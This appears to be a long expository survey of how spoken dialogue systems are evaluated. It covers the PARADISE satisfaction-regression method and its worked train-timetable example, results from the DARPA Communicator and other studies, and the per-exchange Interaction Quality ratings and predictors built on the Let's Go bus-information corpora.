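Total utterances dropped out of the equation even though they had the strongest correlation with satisfaction of the three predictors (−0.91, compared with −0.88 for repairs). Walker and colleagues found that utterances and repairs were also correlated with each other, at 0.91. Calls with many repairs were long, so once the number of repairs was in the regression, the length of the call added little information.

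Callers may still have cared about length even though the equation drops it. An equation that uses kappa and total utterances but leaves out repairs still accounts for 87% of the variance in the invented ratings, and agent B still scores higher. We cannot tell from these sixteen calls whether callers disliked the repairs themselves or the time they took, because hardly any long calls had few repairs. The weight of 0.78 on repairs therefore combines any effects of the two.

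Treating this weight as the effect of repairs alone would be risky for a designer. The fitted equation has no term for length, so it would predict the same satisfaction even if every call also included a two-minute advertisement. It holds only as long as repairs and length are related as they were in the data.

Keeping both predictors would cause a different problem. Hajdinjak and Mihelič explain that when two predictors correlate strongly, small errors in the data can change the weights a great deal. They recommend removing one of any pair whose correlation is above 0.7 or below −0.7, and suggest choosing the less significant one.

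### Scoring part of a conversation

Walker and colleagues label each utterance with the attributes it serves, so they can also calculate kappa and costs for a subdialogue, a stretch of the call about one attribute. They then apply the weights they found for whole calls. This is useful when a designer changes both the way a system confirms cities and the way it lists trains, because a score for the whole call can't separate the effects of two changes that always occur together.

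Their example is the repair of the departure city. Kappa for that attribute alone is 0.70 for agent A and 0.33 for agent B. The average of these is 0.515 and the standard deviation is 0.261, which gives Z-scores of 0.71 and −0.71. For the costs, they assume that agent A takes 6 repair utterances on average to correct the city and agent B takes 1.38, with an overall mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.79. The Z-scores are then 0.72 and −0.94. The predicted performance of the two ways of repairing the city is

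Agent A: 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28

Agent B: 0.40 × (−0.71) − 0.78 × (−0.94) = 0.45.

Walker and colleagues conclude that a system that can use either method should use agent B's. They draw this conclusion from ratings that callers gave only once, after hanging up.

The calculation assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with a whole call also predicts the quality of each part. Walker and colleagues argue that this assumption has a sound basis in theories of dialogue structure, in which the parts of a conversation follow the parts of the task, but they add that it needs empirical testing. Although those theories justify dividing a call by attribute, they don't show that a caller's annoyance divides up in the same way.

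PARADISE would give two identical repair subdialogues the same score even if they affected the caller differently. If callers tolerated a few repairs but lost patience at the sixth, a repair of the departure city at the start of the call would do no harm, while an identical repair of the arrival city later would ruin the call. Later researchers doubted that people judge each part of a call independently of what came before. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model in which a user's current judgement depends on both current events and previous judgements.

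The weights also mean something different when applied to a subdialogue instead of a whole call, because the standard deviations change. The standard deviation of repair utterances is 12.3 across whole calls, so each extra repair lowers performance by about 0.06. Within the subdialogue it is 2.79, so each extra repair lowers performance by 0.28. The value of task success changes much less. As a result, a gain of 0.1 in kappa makes up for nearly two extra repair utterances in a whole call but only about half of one in the subdialogue, a difference that the callers' ratings don't support.

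The kappa scores have a further problem because their mean and standard deviation come from just two numbers. Any two different numbers give Z-scores of 0.71 and −0.71, so agent B would have lost the same 0.28 points for being less successful if its kappa had been 0.69 instead of 0.33. An evaluator with many separate subdialogues to average over could avoid this.

Researchers could test the assumption directly by varying how the system repairs one attribute, keeping the rest of the call the same, and checking whether satisfaction with the whole call changes in the direction the subdialogue scores predict.

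### Adding up success and costs

The performance function adds up separate contributions from success and costs. An extra repair lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the caller gets his train, and the thirtieth repair lowers it as much as the first. Walker and colleagues justify the sum by additive independence, a concept from decision theory which roughly means that the value someone places on one factor does not depend on the level of the others. They write that success and the costs appear to meet this condition, but that satisfaction ratings from future experiments, or other data such as willingness to pay, might show otherwise.

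Even with these invented ratings, the linear equation can predict a rating that is too low. Caller 8 got one attribute out of four right after 30 repair utterances, and the equation predicts a rating of about 0.2, although none of the ratings is below 1.

A call can also go smoothly but end badly, with only one attribute right and no repairs because neither side noticed the mistakes. For such a call, the equation predicts a rating of about 3.7, roughly the same as for a fully successful call with 15 repair utterances. All the unsuccessful calls in the table needed at least 18 repair utterances, so the regression had no data on how people would react to a smooth failure. If the caller never finds out, she may well be satisfied, and 3.7 might even be too low. If she realizes at the end that the train leaves from the wrong city, 3.7 is surely too high, because the smoothness of the call is then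 worth little to her. A plain sum can't make the value of smoothness depend on how the call ends.

Walker and colleagues name three possible remedies if the additive model proves wrong: transforming the data, restructuring the model of what contributes to satisfaction, or adding interaction terms. An interaction term is an extra predictor, such as N(κ) multiplied by N(repair utterances), which lets the effect of repairs on satisfaction depend on task success. Each interaction term adds a weight to the model, and sixteen callers would not be enough to estimate it reliably.

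The weighted sum is still a reasonable place to start, because its weights are easy to read and an evaluator can fit it to a modest number of calls. The evaluator can also check the prediction errors for patterns, such as consistently overrating short calls that failed.

### Limits that the inventors concede

Kappa is the same for all correct answers, even if some are more useful. Walker and colleagues give the example of one system that suggests an express train and another that suggests a slow local one. If both trains match the key, both calls have a kappa of 1. A system might also volunteer a useful fact that the caller didn't ask for, which would add utterances to the call without raising kappa. The performance function could rank the more helpful system lower, and Walker and colleagues note that better solutions may well come from calls with higher costs.

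They propose two solutions to this problem. One is a version of kappa for interval scales, which can count some answers as closer to the ideal than others. The other is to replace kappa with a measure designed for the particular service, such as the length of the journey the caller ended up with. This would capture the difference between the trains, but it couldn't be used to compare a timetable service with an email reader, and allowing such comparisons was one of the reasons for choosing kappa.

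Walker and colleagues also urge caution in applying the weights from one performance function to other systems or tasks. They recommend re-estimating the weights over many tasks and strategies to see which factors keep their influence.

One reason to interpret the weights cautiously is that they depend on how much each measure varied in the experiment, as well as on how much callers care about it. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, an early application to real users, kappa was not a significant predictor because users completed the task in 33 of 36 cases. This does not show that those users were indifferent to failure, since hardly any of them had experienced it. An evaluator who applied that equation to a system that often failed would give failure no weight.

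Z-scores create a similar difficulty. A score of 0 means average for the calls in that experiment, so the same score in two studies need not mean that callers were equally satisfied. If Walker and colleagues had added a third agent, far worse than the other two, the scores of agents A and B would have risen without any change in their calls. To score a new system with an old equation, an evaluator needs the old means and standard deviations as well as the weights, and has to assume that the new callers have similar expectations and patience to the old ones.

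## How well PARADISE models predicted satisfaction on real systems

Walker and colleagues invented the callers in their worked example, so the 92% of variance their equation explained does not show how well the method predicts real people's satisfaction. From 1998 on, researchers fitted the same kind of equation to ratings from people who called email, railway, travel and weather services, and once to calls between library patrons and librarians. The equations for automated services usually explained between a quarter and a half of the variance in satisfaction, and their weights changed from study to study.

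### The first studies with callers

In their 1998 case studies, Walker and colleagues derived one performance function for ELVIS, an email reader, and another for TOOT, a train timetable agent. They intended such functions to help designers predict how callers would rate a future version of an agent, and to give the agent feedback from which it could learn which of its behaviours worked best.

The mean recognition score, which measures how accurately the system recognized callers' speech, was the strongest predictor of satisfaction in these case studies and in several follow-ups by some of the same researchers. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, who reviewed this work, add that other predictors can gain or lose significance when the recognizer improves. After improving the recognizer, designers may therefore no longer be able to rely on the old equation's weights to set priorities.

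A satisfaction model can replace user surveys only if it predicts ratings for calls it wasn't fitted to. In *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Performance*, Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) therefore trained linear and tree-based models on part of their data and tested them on the rest, across experimental conditions, groups of users and two systems. They concluded that the models generalized well from one system to the other, and called them a first approximation to a general model of usability.

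Later results were less encouraging. Möller and Ward, in *A Framework for Model-based Evaluation of Spoken Dialog Systems*, reported that PARADISE models trained on one system sometimes predicted satisfaction with another, but at other times had low accuracy. They also found that the models did not reliably predict individual users' judgements, typically explaining only 40–50% of the variance even in the data used to fit the weights.

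If an equation accounts for 45% of the variance in satisfaction ratings, its errors have a standard deviation √(1 − 0.45) = 0.74 times that of the ratings. Guessing the average rating for every caller would produce errors with the same standard deviation as the ratings, so the equation reduces the typical error for a single caller by only about a quarter.

### Nine travel systems in 2000

The DARPA Communicator evaluations supplied much more data. In June 2000, the organizers asked each caller to phone nine travel-planning systems once each, seven times with a set itinerary and twice to plan a trip of their own. From the 662 resulting calls, Walker and colleagues derived this equation, with every measure in standard deviations:

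Satisfaction = 0.45 × task completion − 0.15 × task duration + 0.12 × average length of system turns + 0.17 × word accuracy.

Task completion had three levels: the caller booked the assigned trip, booked some other trip, or booked nothing. The equation accounted for 37% of the variance in user satisfaction. Completion and recognition had also been significant in the earlier studies. Duration was now significant too, and Walker and colleagues thought this might be because these calls varied more in length.

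The logs counted a system's turns without distinguishing a request for a date from a fare quote or an apology for an error. Walker and colleagues therefore labelled each system utterance by its type, such as an offer or a request for information; by whether it concerned the trip, the communication itself or how to use the system; and by which of 14 subtasks it served, such as the date or the hotel. Software could assign the labels by matching patterns, because the systems built their utterances from a limited set of templates. Adding eight measures derived from these labels raised the share of variance in satisfaction explained by the model from 37% to 42%.

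Most of the eight seem to have worked as landmarks that showed how far a call got. A system usually asks whether the caller wants a return flight only after it has understood the first leg, and it acknowledges a car rental only after the caller has accepted a flight. Counting such utterances therefore captures progress that a three-level completion score does not. Walker and colleagues point out that satisfaction should be lowest for a caller whom the system cuts off at once, higher for one who never gets it to understand his destination, and higher still for one who conveys a full travel plan but fails to book. The other weights fit this reading. When the landmarks were added to the equation, the weight on completion fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the weight on duration went from −0.15 to −0.31, so a call's length counted more heavily against it once the equation accounted for progress.

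Adding predictors to a regression never lowers the variance it explains in the data used to fit it, so part of the five-point gain could be luck. Eight useless predictors would add about one point on average in 662 calls, and somewhat more when researchers pick the best eight from a longer list, as they did here. Walker and colleagues had not yet tested the equations on unseen calls and said that they needed to.

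One of the eight measures, explicit confirmation, bears on the dispute between agents A and B. More explicit confirmation went with higher satisfaction, with a weight of 0.11. But unlike agent A, the Communicator systems did not check every item separately. They confirmed all the trip details once before searching the database, or asked outright after repeated misunderstandings. The result therefore supports a single check at the right moment, but leaves open whether callers would accept agent A's item-by-item checks.

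### Eight systems over six months

The organizers changed the design in 2001 to bring it closer to real use. About 290 frequent travellers each phoned one assigned system repeatedly over six months. More than half of the 1,242 calls were about trips the callers intended to take, and 350 involved complex itineraries with several legs, hotels and cars. In *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002) fitted a new equation and compared it with one for 2000 that now used sentence accuracy instead of word accuracy.

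| Measure | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of system turns | 0.14 (in time) | 0.41 (in words) |
| Recognition of sentences | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (error rate) |
| Overlaps between system and user turns | not in the equation | −0.15 |
| User words per turn | not in the equation | 0.04 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |

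The same four factors were strongest in both years, but in a different order. Completion had by far the largest weight in 2000, and duration had the largest in 2001. Based on the 2000 results, a designer with a fixed budget would have concentrated on getting more callers to a booking, and based on the 2001 results, on shortening calls.

Walker and colleagues attribute the fall from 38% to 27% to greater variability in the 2001 calls. The tasks differed more in complexity. One group of callers made four calls about real trips, while another also worked through six set scenarios. And people used one system for months instead of trying all of them within a few days.

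Varied calls make a regression fit worse when the same event means different things in different calls, because a single set of weights can't express that. Ten minutes may be tedious for a simple round trip and quick for a three-city tour with hotels. Someone calling a system for the eighth time may also judge it by the previous seven calls, which none of the predictors record. Variety alone doesn't worsen the fit, since a wider spread of good and bad calls usually makes a relation easier to detect.

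The completion measure had also changed, from annotators checking each itinerary to callers reporting whether they had finished. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy*, found that the instructions for this question had confused callers until the organizers corrected them around 1 July. The confusion can't explain much of the fall, because the result changed for only 48 calls, less than 4% of the total, when Sanders and Le replaced the doubtful answers with the system builders' annotations.

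Hastie, Prasad and Walker, in *Automatic Evaluation*, dropped the assumption that every measure has the same effect in every call. They used a regression tree, which sorts calls by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one rating for each group. They trained the tree on 994 of the calls from 2001 and tested it on the other 248. It explained 38% of the variance in satisfaction on the test calls, whereas the linear equation had explained 27% on the calls used to fit it. Some of the improvement may have come from extra measures, such as the type of phone. Callers on corded phones were more satisfied, probably because the recognizer made fewer errors. The dialogue-act labels added only about two percentage points.

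The tree did much worse when software supplied all the measures. Hastie and colleagues trained a program to infer task completion from the system's utterances. It was right for 85% of calls, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common outcome. When these estimates replaced the hand-labelled outcomes, the tree explained 23% of the variance in satisfaction instead of 38%. An evaluator who hopes to do without surveys has to rely on such estimates, because nobody has labelled the calls.

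Twenty years later, Georgila's *Comparing Regression Methods for Dialogue System Evaluation on a Richly Annotated Corpus* used the 2001 data to predict the answer to each of the five survey questions separately. She trained models on 500 calls and tested them on 506 others, using 16 measures of duration, recognition errors and the travel details that the system had collected. Linear regression's predictions correlated with the actual answers at only 0.35 for the ease of the task and 0.14 for whether callers knew what to say, which corresponds to about 12% and 2% of the variance. The best non-linear methods reached 0.50 and 0.27. Her task was harder than Hastie and colleagues', since the answer to one question is noisier than a total of five and none of her measures directly recorded whether the caller got a booking. Even so, predictions this weak about whether a particular caller knew what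 to say are of little use for deciding which callers need help.

### When a long call is a good call

PARADISE treats time as something to minimize, and duration has a negative weight in both Communicator equations. But the regression tree predicted lower ratings for long calls only when the task was simple, not when the caller was also arranging a hotel or a car. For calls with more than 110 turns spent on the task, it predicted a rating of 15.2, just above the midpoint of the 5-to-25 scale, if the caller had completed at least some of the task. The prediction was higher still if the system had acknowledged more than three bookings, presumably because the caller had booked several legs of a journey.

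Calls can also be too short. Möller and Ward argue that the best number of turns for a task is not zero, at least for inexperienced users, and that a very low number is as sure a sign of trouble as a very high one. A call may last only two turns, for example, because the caller gave up. A linear equation can't represent this, because it can only treat more turns as always better or always worse. Georgila adds, citing earlier research, that long dialogues may show engagement and satisfaction, depending on the task.

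In both years, callers were more satisfied when the system's turns were longer, a more puzzling result. Walker and colleagues at first suspected that long turns were those in which the system read out flights, so turn length would show whether the caller had got far enough to hear any. To test this on the 2000 data, they removed turn length from the equation to see whether the amount of flight information would become significant in its place. It did not, and the fit got worse, so they left the finding unexplained.

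Another possible reason is that each regression weight describes the effect of one measure while the others stay the same. If two calls both last five minutes, the one with longer system turns has fewer of them, and so probably fewer questions, corrections and waits. Callers may therefore have been rewarding fewer turns rather than a talkative system. This would fit the 2001 equation, in which duration and words per turn have large weights of opposite sign (−0.44 and 0.41). If so, padding every prompt would probably not raise satisfaction.

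### Taking the speech recognizer away

Hajdinjak and Mihelič suspected that recognition errors hide the effects of other factors, because callers can't reliably judge the lesser qualities of a dialogue manager while the system keeps mishearing them. They therefore ran two Wizard-of-Oz experiments on their Slovenian weather service, in which a human wizard interpreted callers' speech. In the first, with 76 users, the wizard also decided what the system should do next. In the second, with 68 users, a newly written dialogue manager decided.

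The users looked up a particular forecast and then responded to a described situation that would prompt further questions. Hajdinjak and Mihelič calculated 25 measures of the calls, including several new ones about the database, such as how often the system replied that it had no information. They selected among these measures by backward elimination, which starts with all the predictors and repeatedly drops the one whose removal worsens the fit least, stopping when any further removal would worsen it too much. They fitted one equation to the total of all eight survey questions and another to the four they had chosen to judge the dialogue manager.

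| Experiment | Rating predicted | Equation | Variance explained | Before removing outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All eight questions | −0.69 × "no data" replies − 0.16 × referrals to available data | 58% | 44% |
| First | Four questions | −0.61 × "no data" replies − 0.16 × referrals to available data + 0.21 × caller's belief that the task was complete | 59% | 39% |
| Second | All eight questions | −0.30 × share of checking moves + 0.18 × kappa − 0.23 × elapsed time | 26% | 18% |
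| Second | Four questions | −0.35 × share of checking moves + 0.35 × kappa + 0.35 × share of moves that gave information − 0.17 × share of abandoned requests | 46% | 34% |

The two experiments used the same service and the same questionnaire, yet the equations for the dialogue manager have no predictor in common. Hajdinjak and Mihelič have a sensible explanation for one difference. The weather data was very sparse, and users of the first system were unhappy when they heard that a forecast didn't exist. The new dialogue manager consistently steered users towards forecasts that did exist, after which "no data" replies no longer affected satisfaction. If that explanation is right, the equations changed because the system had improved.

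The differences between equations could instead be due to chance. With 25 candidate measures and about 70 users, some measures will fit the ratings by luck, and a different set will do so in the next experiment. Hajdinjak and Mihelič themselves warn that the variance explained rises with the number of predictors, and they say that researchers still need to find out why equations for the same rating differ so much.

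Outliers are another reason for caution. Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about 10% of the observations because they lay abnormally far from the rest, which is common practice in regression. In the first experiment, removing seven or eight people raised the variance explained in the four-question rating by 20 percentage points. An evaluator can't discard real callers for reacting unusually, so the figures from before the removal are a better guide to how such a model would perform in service.

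The experiments only indirectly support the claim that recognition errors mask the effects of other predictors. Kappa was close to 1 in both (0.94 and 0.98), and it mattered less than recognition usually does. But Hajdinjak and Mihelič did not run the same dialogue manager with a real recognizer, so they could not show that the other predictors would have disappeared. The Communicator data are evidence against the claim. Sanders and Le found that recognition errors had little effect on satisfaction in 2001 as long as the system got fewer than about 35–40% of the words wrong, and that recognition accuracy alone accounted for little of the variation in satisfaction. Duration and completion had larger weights than recognition in the 2001 equation, even though the recognizers made plenty of errors. Duration may have included some of the harm from those errors, since correcting a misheard city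 takes time.

The Slovenian users may also not have rated each quality separately. In the first experiment, the number of "no data" replies was the most significant predictor of five different answers, including whether the system's voice was easy to understand. A missing forecast can't make a voice less clear, so disappointed users probably marked the system down on everything.

Sanders and Le noticed something similar in the Communicator surveys. Each caller in 2001 used a single system, so their answers about its voice should have stayed about the same from call to call, but they didn't. Answers to two other questions, about the ease of the task and knowing what to say, accounted for over 46% of the variance in the answers about the voice. Sanders and Le concluded that callers had not known how to interpret the question, and they measured satisfaction only by whether callers said they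 would use the system regularly. Hone and Graham's objection to adding up unlike questions therefore matters in practice, because an equation fitted to the total has to predict answers that did not measure what the researchers intended.

### Librarians and patrons

When two people talk, speech recognition is rarely a problem and the service usually succeeds, so Passonneau and colleagues expected task success and dialogue costs alone to predict satisfaction poorly. They recorded phone calls to a New York library that lends braille and recorded books, and used 76 in which patrons asked for books. A request counted as successful if the librarian identified a specific book, even if the library couldn't lend it at the time.

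Two annotators, not the patrons, rated the calls. They listened to the recordings and answered a ten-question survey on the patrons' behalf, so the study measures how satisfied the patrons sounded. The scores were high, ranging only from 3.8 to 4.7 out of 5. More than 90% of the requests succeeded, so a regression had little variation in success to use. The least successful call, in which the librarian identified 62.5% of the books, still scored 4.7. That call included many requests, some of them for any book by a certain author, and the two speakers often talked at the same time.

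Passonneau and colleagues therefore added measures that PARADISE studies don't normally include. One was the number of open-ended requests, since helping someone work out what they want can be worth the extra turns. Others counted overlapping speech, which the researchers thought might signal competition to speak while the two speakers were choosing a book, and rapport while they were chatting about something else.

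One study tested 50 measures on 50 calls and kept the other 26 calls for a check. A model with 30 measures accounted for 91% of the variance in satisfaction in the 50 calls, and a model with 15 accounted for 53%. The same 15 measures accounted for 79% in the other 26 calls.

These figures are mostly a product of small samples, although they are higher than any from the automated services. A regression on *p* predictors unrelated to the ratings of *n* calls will still explain about *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variance on average. For the reduced model, that is roughly 30% in the first group and 60% in the second. The second figure was also not a test of prediction, because the researchers estimated new weights for the 26 calls. The weight on the share of successful requests was 0.36 in the first group and −0.04 in the second.

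The evidence for rapport is weak. Overlapping speech outside the book requests significantly predicted lower satisfaction in the 26 calls (weight −0.06), but in the 50 calls its weight was slightly positive and not significant. The sign of a single weight means little when the equation includes so many related measures, and Passonneau and colleagues offered rapport only as a speculation. The call with the lowest success and a score of 4.7 is better evidence for their starting point, because it shows that people can enjoy a conversation that falls short of its goal.

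### Predicting averages and predicting persons

PARADISE worked better for questions about a whole population of callers. Möller and Ward describe a smart-home study in which Engelbrecht and Möller used a PARADISE-style model to find the lowest acceptable recognition rate and got the same threshold as they did from the users' own judgements. The Communicator results also changed in the direction that the 2000 equation would have predicted. By 2001, the systems recognized speech more accurately and completed more round trips, simple trips took about as long as before, and satisfaction with round trips rose. This is only weak confirmation, because the organizers had also changed the callers, the scenarios and the payment.

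A system's average satisfaction is easier to predict than satisfaction with a single call because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The 2001 equation leaves an error of √(1 − 0.27) = 0.85 standard deviations for a single call. Each system received about 155 calls, so if the errors were independent, the error in a system's average would be 0.85/√155, or 0.07 standard deviations. But the same people called repeatedly, and a generous caller probably gives high ratings every time, so the errors are probably not independent. Counting the 36 or so callers per system instead of the calls gives 0.14, which is still much smaller than the error for a single call.

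Averaging over many calls removes only the errors that vary from caller to caller. Möller and Ward note that the standard measures taken from calls include no index of the quality of the system's speech. If a system has an unpleasant voice, an equation without such an index will overestimate satisfaction for nearly all its callers, and averaging over more calls won't correct this. Such errors may partly explain why equations transfer well between some systems and badly between others.

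Möller and Ward think it over-ambitious to predict a single figure for overall value directly from logged measures, because different services need different things. A system that lets five-year-old girls talk to Barbie may need a good voice and some unpredictability, but not much accuracy or speed. A system that gives information to police officers on patrol would need these qualities weighted very differently. They suggest predicting separate dimensions of perceived quality, such as speed or mental effort, because users may agree more readily on these, and letting each service's operator decide how much each dimension counts.

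They also compare dialogue with telephone speech quality, where prediction works. Models that estimate how listeners will rate speech samples sent over a telephone network reach an average correlation of about 0.93 with the actual ratings, and companies use them to plan and monitor networks. These models assess only one signal and can draw on a good account of how hearing works. A caller's perception of a dialogue system depends on a whole interaction, and researchers understand much less about how people judge that.

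PARADISE also reduces the interaction to totals and averages before making a prediction, which loses the order of events. Möller and Ward proposed that a model predict the final judgement from a sequence of measures, one set for each exchange.

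## Interaction Quality: expert ratings at every exchange

Interaction Quality (IQ) is a score from 1 to 5 that an expert gives at each exchange of a recorded call, judging the dialogue up to that point. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker proposed it in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (2011) because PARADISE scores a call only after it has ended. A system that could estimate quality during a call could change its strategy or transfer the caller to a human operator. Designers could also use the scores to find the exchange where a call went wrong.

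### Why experts, and why the call so far

Callers can hardly rate their own calls at every exchange. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, point out that callers would have to press a button or speak a score each time, which would lengthen a call that most of them want to finish quickly. In one earlier laboratory study, the system stopped after every step while the user voted. Experts can rate recordings of real calls without interrupting the callers.

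Schmitt and colleagues also wanted to avoid the large differences between users' ratings, which partly reflect the synthesized voice, the surroundings and users' general attitude to talking machines. They expected experts to disregard these influences and concentrate on how the dialogue was going. They accepted that only users can determine their own satisfaction, so they called the experts' score Interaction Quality. Their experts were advanced students of computer science and engineering. They needed some experience with dialogue systems but no special standing in the field.

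IQ also differs from a rating of a single reply, which measures whether the reply was sensible at that moment. An IQ rater judges how the caller would feel about the call so far, taking earlier mistakes into account but not later exchanges.

### The rules for raters

In earlier work by another group, two experts rated each turn of a conversation on seven-point scales for smoothness, closeness and willingness to continue. The rank correlations between their ratings were only 0.04 to 0.32. A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put all the turns in the same order, and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Schmitt and colleagues therefore wrote sixteen guidelines, under which raters should mirror the user's point of view as objectively as possible. Besides defining the exchange and the scale, the guidelines cover the following points.

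- **Start:** Every dialogue starts at 5, and the first user input also gets a 5, because nothing has happened yet that anyone could rate.
- **Size of changes:** The score generally moves by one point at most from one exchange to the next. It can fall by two points for hot anger or sudden frustration, and straight to 1 if the dialogue obviously collapses, for example when the caller hangs up in understandable frustration.
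- **History:** A dialogue that has gone badly for a long time should take some time to recover, and the rater should be more critical of the rest of it. If it ends with a reasonable result, the score can still rise.
- **Caller's behaviour:** Anger and requests for help can lower the score but don't have to, and the rater should try to work out whether the dialogue caused the anger. If callers realize that they should adapt their way of speaking and then succeed, the score can rise by two points.
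- **Requests the system can't handle:** If the system replies that a request is out of scope, the rater can count the task as completed and leave the score unchanged.
- **New queries:** The rater should judge each independent query in a call without regard to the earlier ones, but its first score should equal the last score of the previous query.

The last rule works against its own purpose. If the first query ended at 1 and the score can rise by only one point per exchange, a flawless second query needs four more exchanges to reach 5. The rule on out-of-scope requests also departs from the user's point of view, since a caller who needed that bus time may be quite unhappy.

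With these guidelines, the raters' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72. Some of the improvement over the earlier work must come from the rules, because raters who all start at 5 and move one step at a time can't drift far apart early in a call. The earlier experts also rated other qualities, in other kinds of conversation.

### A call that ends at 1

The calls came from Let's Go, a telephone service run by Carnegie Mellon University that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. *Interaction Quality Estimation in Spoken Dialogue Systems Using Hybrid-HMMs* (Ultes and Minker, 2014) prints one complete call with its scores. The table below summarizes the call.

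| Exchanges | What happened | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The system welcomed the caller and explained how to get help. | 5 |
| 3 | It asked what it could do, and the recognizer returned a jumble of places, bus routes and times. | 5 |
| 4 | It asked whether the caller was leaving from Oakland, and the caller answered "Oakland". | 4 |
| 5–6 | It asked again, and the caller said yes. | 4 |
| 7 | It asked for the destination, and the recognizer returned both Squirrel Hill and Fifth Avenue. | 4 |
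| 8–9 | It asked whether Fifth Avenue was correct, and the caller said yes. | 5 |
| 10–11 | It asked for the day and the time. | 4 |
| 12–14 | The caller confirmed 11 a.m., and the system began its search. | 5 |
| 15 | It announced that Oakland and Fifth Avenue were the same stop and asked for a different start or end point. | 3 |
| 16 | It explained how to start a new query or end the call, and the recognizer returned a bus number. | 2 |
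| 17–21 | It repeated the two options five times, and the recognizer returned fragments such as "start wh". | 1 |
| 22 | It repeated them once more, and the caller said goodbye. | 1 |
| 23 | It thanked the caller and said goodbye. | 1 |

The recognizer's jumbled result at exchange 3 did not lower the score, because the first user input always gets a 5. The score fell when the system had to ask about Oakland twice and recovered once the caller confirmed the destination. The transcript shows no reason for the fall at exchange 10. The printed score is the median of three raters' scores, so one rater changing a score can sometimes move it.

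The call's median score was 5 at exchanges 12 to 14, even though the system was already searching for a trip that didn't exist. The raters were not supposed to take later exchanges into account. When the problem became apparent at exchange 15, the median fell to 3. At least two raters must have given a 5 before the fall and at least two a 3 or lower after it, so at least one rater dropped by two points or more between consecutive exchanges.

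From exchange 16 to exchange 21 the system failed six times in a row to get a usable answer, although the fragments suggest that the caller was trying to start a new query. The score fell to 1, the minimum, at the second failure. The system's reply at exchange 17, "You can say start a new query, or goodbye", is short, clear and accurate, and would seem fine on its own. It got a 1 because the caller still had no bus time and the system had just failed to use the previous answer. The longer version of the prompt got a 2 at exchange 16 and a 1 at exchange 18, although its wording was the same. The polite farewell also got a 1, since it did nothing to repair the call.

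Many calls recover from a bad stretch. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) reports on 531 Let's Go conversations that three experienced customer service agents rated under simplified guidelines. The average final score was 3.78, but the average of each call's lowest score was 2.44. Looking only at final scores would miss much of the trouble, so combining a call's exchange scores into one is a separate problem.

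### The LEGO corpora and the median rater

For the LEGO corpus, Schmitt and colleagues had three raters score 200 Let's Go calls from 2006, with 4,885 exchanges in all. The callers were members of the public who needed a bus, rather than laboratory participants doing set tasks.

The raters rarely agreed exactly. All three gave different scores at 21% of the exchanges, and the average kappa between raters was 0.31. Later papers report 0.54 for the same corpus, using a weighted kappa that gives partial credit when scores are close. Ultes and Minker consider this quite good for a difficult task, since two raters who see the same problem still disagree if one lowers the score an exchange earlier than the other.

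Because the three scores often differed, a majority vote could not settle every label. Schmitt and colleagues compared the mean, rounded to a whole number, with the median, or middle score. For scores of 5, 4 and 1, the rounded mean is 3, which nobody gave, and the median is 4. Schmitt and colleagues chose the median because individual raters agreed with it at 70% of exchanges and with the mean at 61%. This comparison somewhat favored the median, which always equals at least one of the three scores. The mean had a slightly higher rank correlation with the raters' scores (0.88 against 0.87). Still, the median has a practical advantage because one eccentric rater can't move it far.

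In *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*, Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues added 201 calls from 2007, again with three raters and the same guidelines. Ulm University offers the combined corpus for download as the *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let's Go Database (LEGOv2)*.

| Corpus | Year of calls | Calls | Exchanges | Weighted kappa | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
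| LEGO | 2006 | 200 | 4,885 | 0.54 | 3.39 |
| LEGOext | 2007 | 201 | 4,753 | 0.50 | 4.46 |
| LEGOv2 (both) | 2006–2007 | 401 | 9,638 | 0.52 | not reported |

The similar kappas suggest that other raters can apply the guidelines about as consistently. Ultes and colleagues suggest that the higher average in 2007 may be due to improvements in the bus system. But no single group of raters scored both sets, so more lenient raters could also explain some of the difference.

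The wording of the scale also changed. The 2011 guidelines run from "bad" to "excellent", whereas the downloadable version runs from "extremely unsatisfied" to "satisfied". The newer top label better describes a call in which nothing has happened yet, but raters using it must judge the caller's state of mind rather than the interaction.

### Predicting the score from the log

Schmitt and colleagues then trained a program to predict the median score. They used 52 features, of which software could take 47 directly from the system's logs. The others included labels for the type of each utterance and a person's judgement of how angry the caller sounded. The features describe the call at three levels:

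- The exchange level covers the current exchange, for example whether the recognizer accepted the caller's words and how confident it was.
- The window level covers the last three exchanges, for example how many of them ended in a rejection.
- The dialogue level covers everything so far, for example the total number of rejections or the average confidence.

Suppose only exchanges 16 to 21 in the call above were logged as rejections. At exchange 20, the rejection count would be one at the exchange level, three at the window level and five at the dialogue level.

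The program was a support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples to separate two classes by the widest possible margin. To choose among five scores, it combines several two-way decisions. Schmitt and colleagues measured its success by unweighted average recall, which is the share of exchanges with each score that the program classified correctly, averaged over the five scores. This prevents a program from doing well by always guessing the most common score. In the 2007 calls, always guessing 5 would be right at 69% of exchanges, but the average recall would be only 0.2, since recall would be 1 for one score and 0 for the other four.

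With all 47 automatic features, the program reached a recall of 0.58. Choosing the 20 most useful features on a separate set of calls raised recall to 0.62. Features from the speech recognizer alone gave 0.61, and hand-made anger labels did not improve on the selected automatic features. The most informative features were running totals for the whole call, above all the number of times the recognizer had rejected the caller's speech.

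The program did best at the ends of the scale. It found 87% of the exchanges with a score of 5 and 64% of those with a score of 1, but only 41% of those with a score of 2. Of the 264 exchanges the raters scored 1, it gave 62 a score of 3 or higher. A system relying on it to decide when to call in a human operator would have missed many callers in serious trouble, and Schmitt and colleagues advised against using it in live systems yet.

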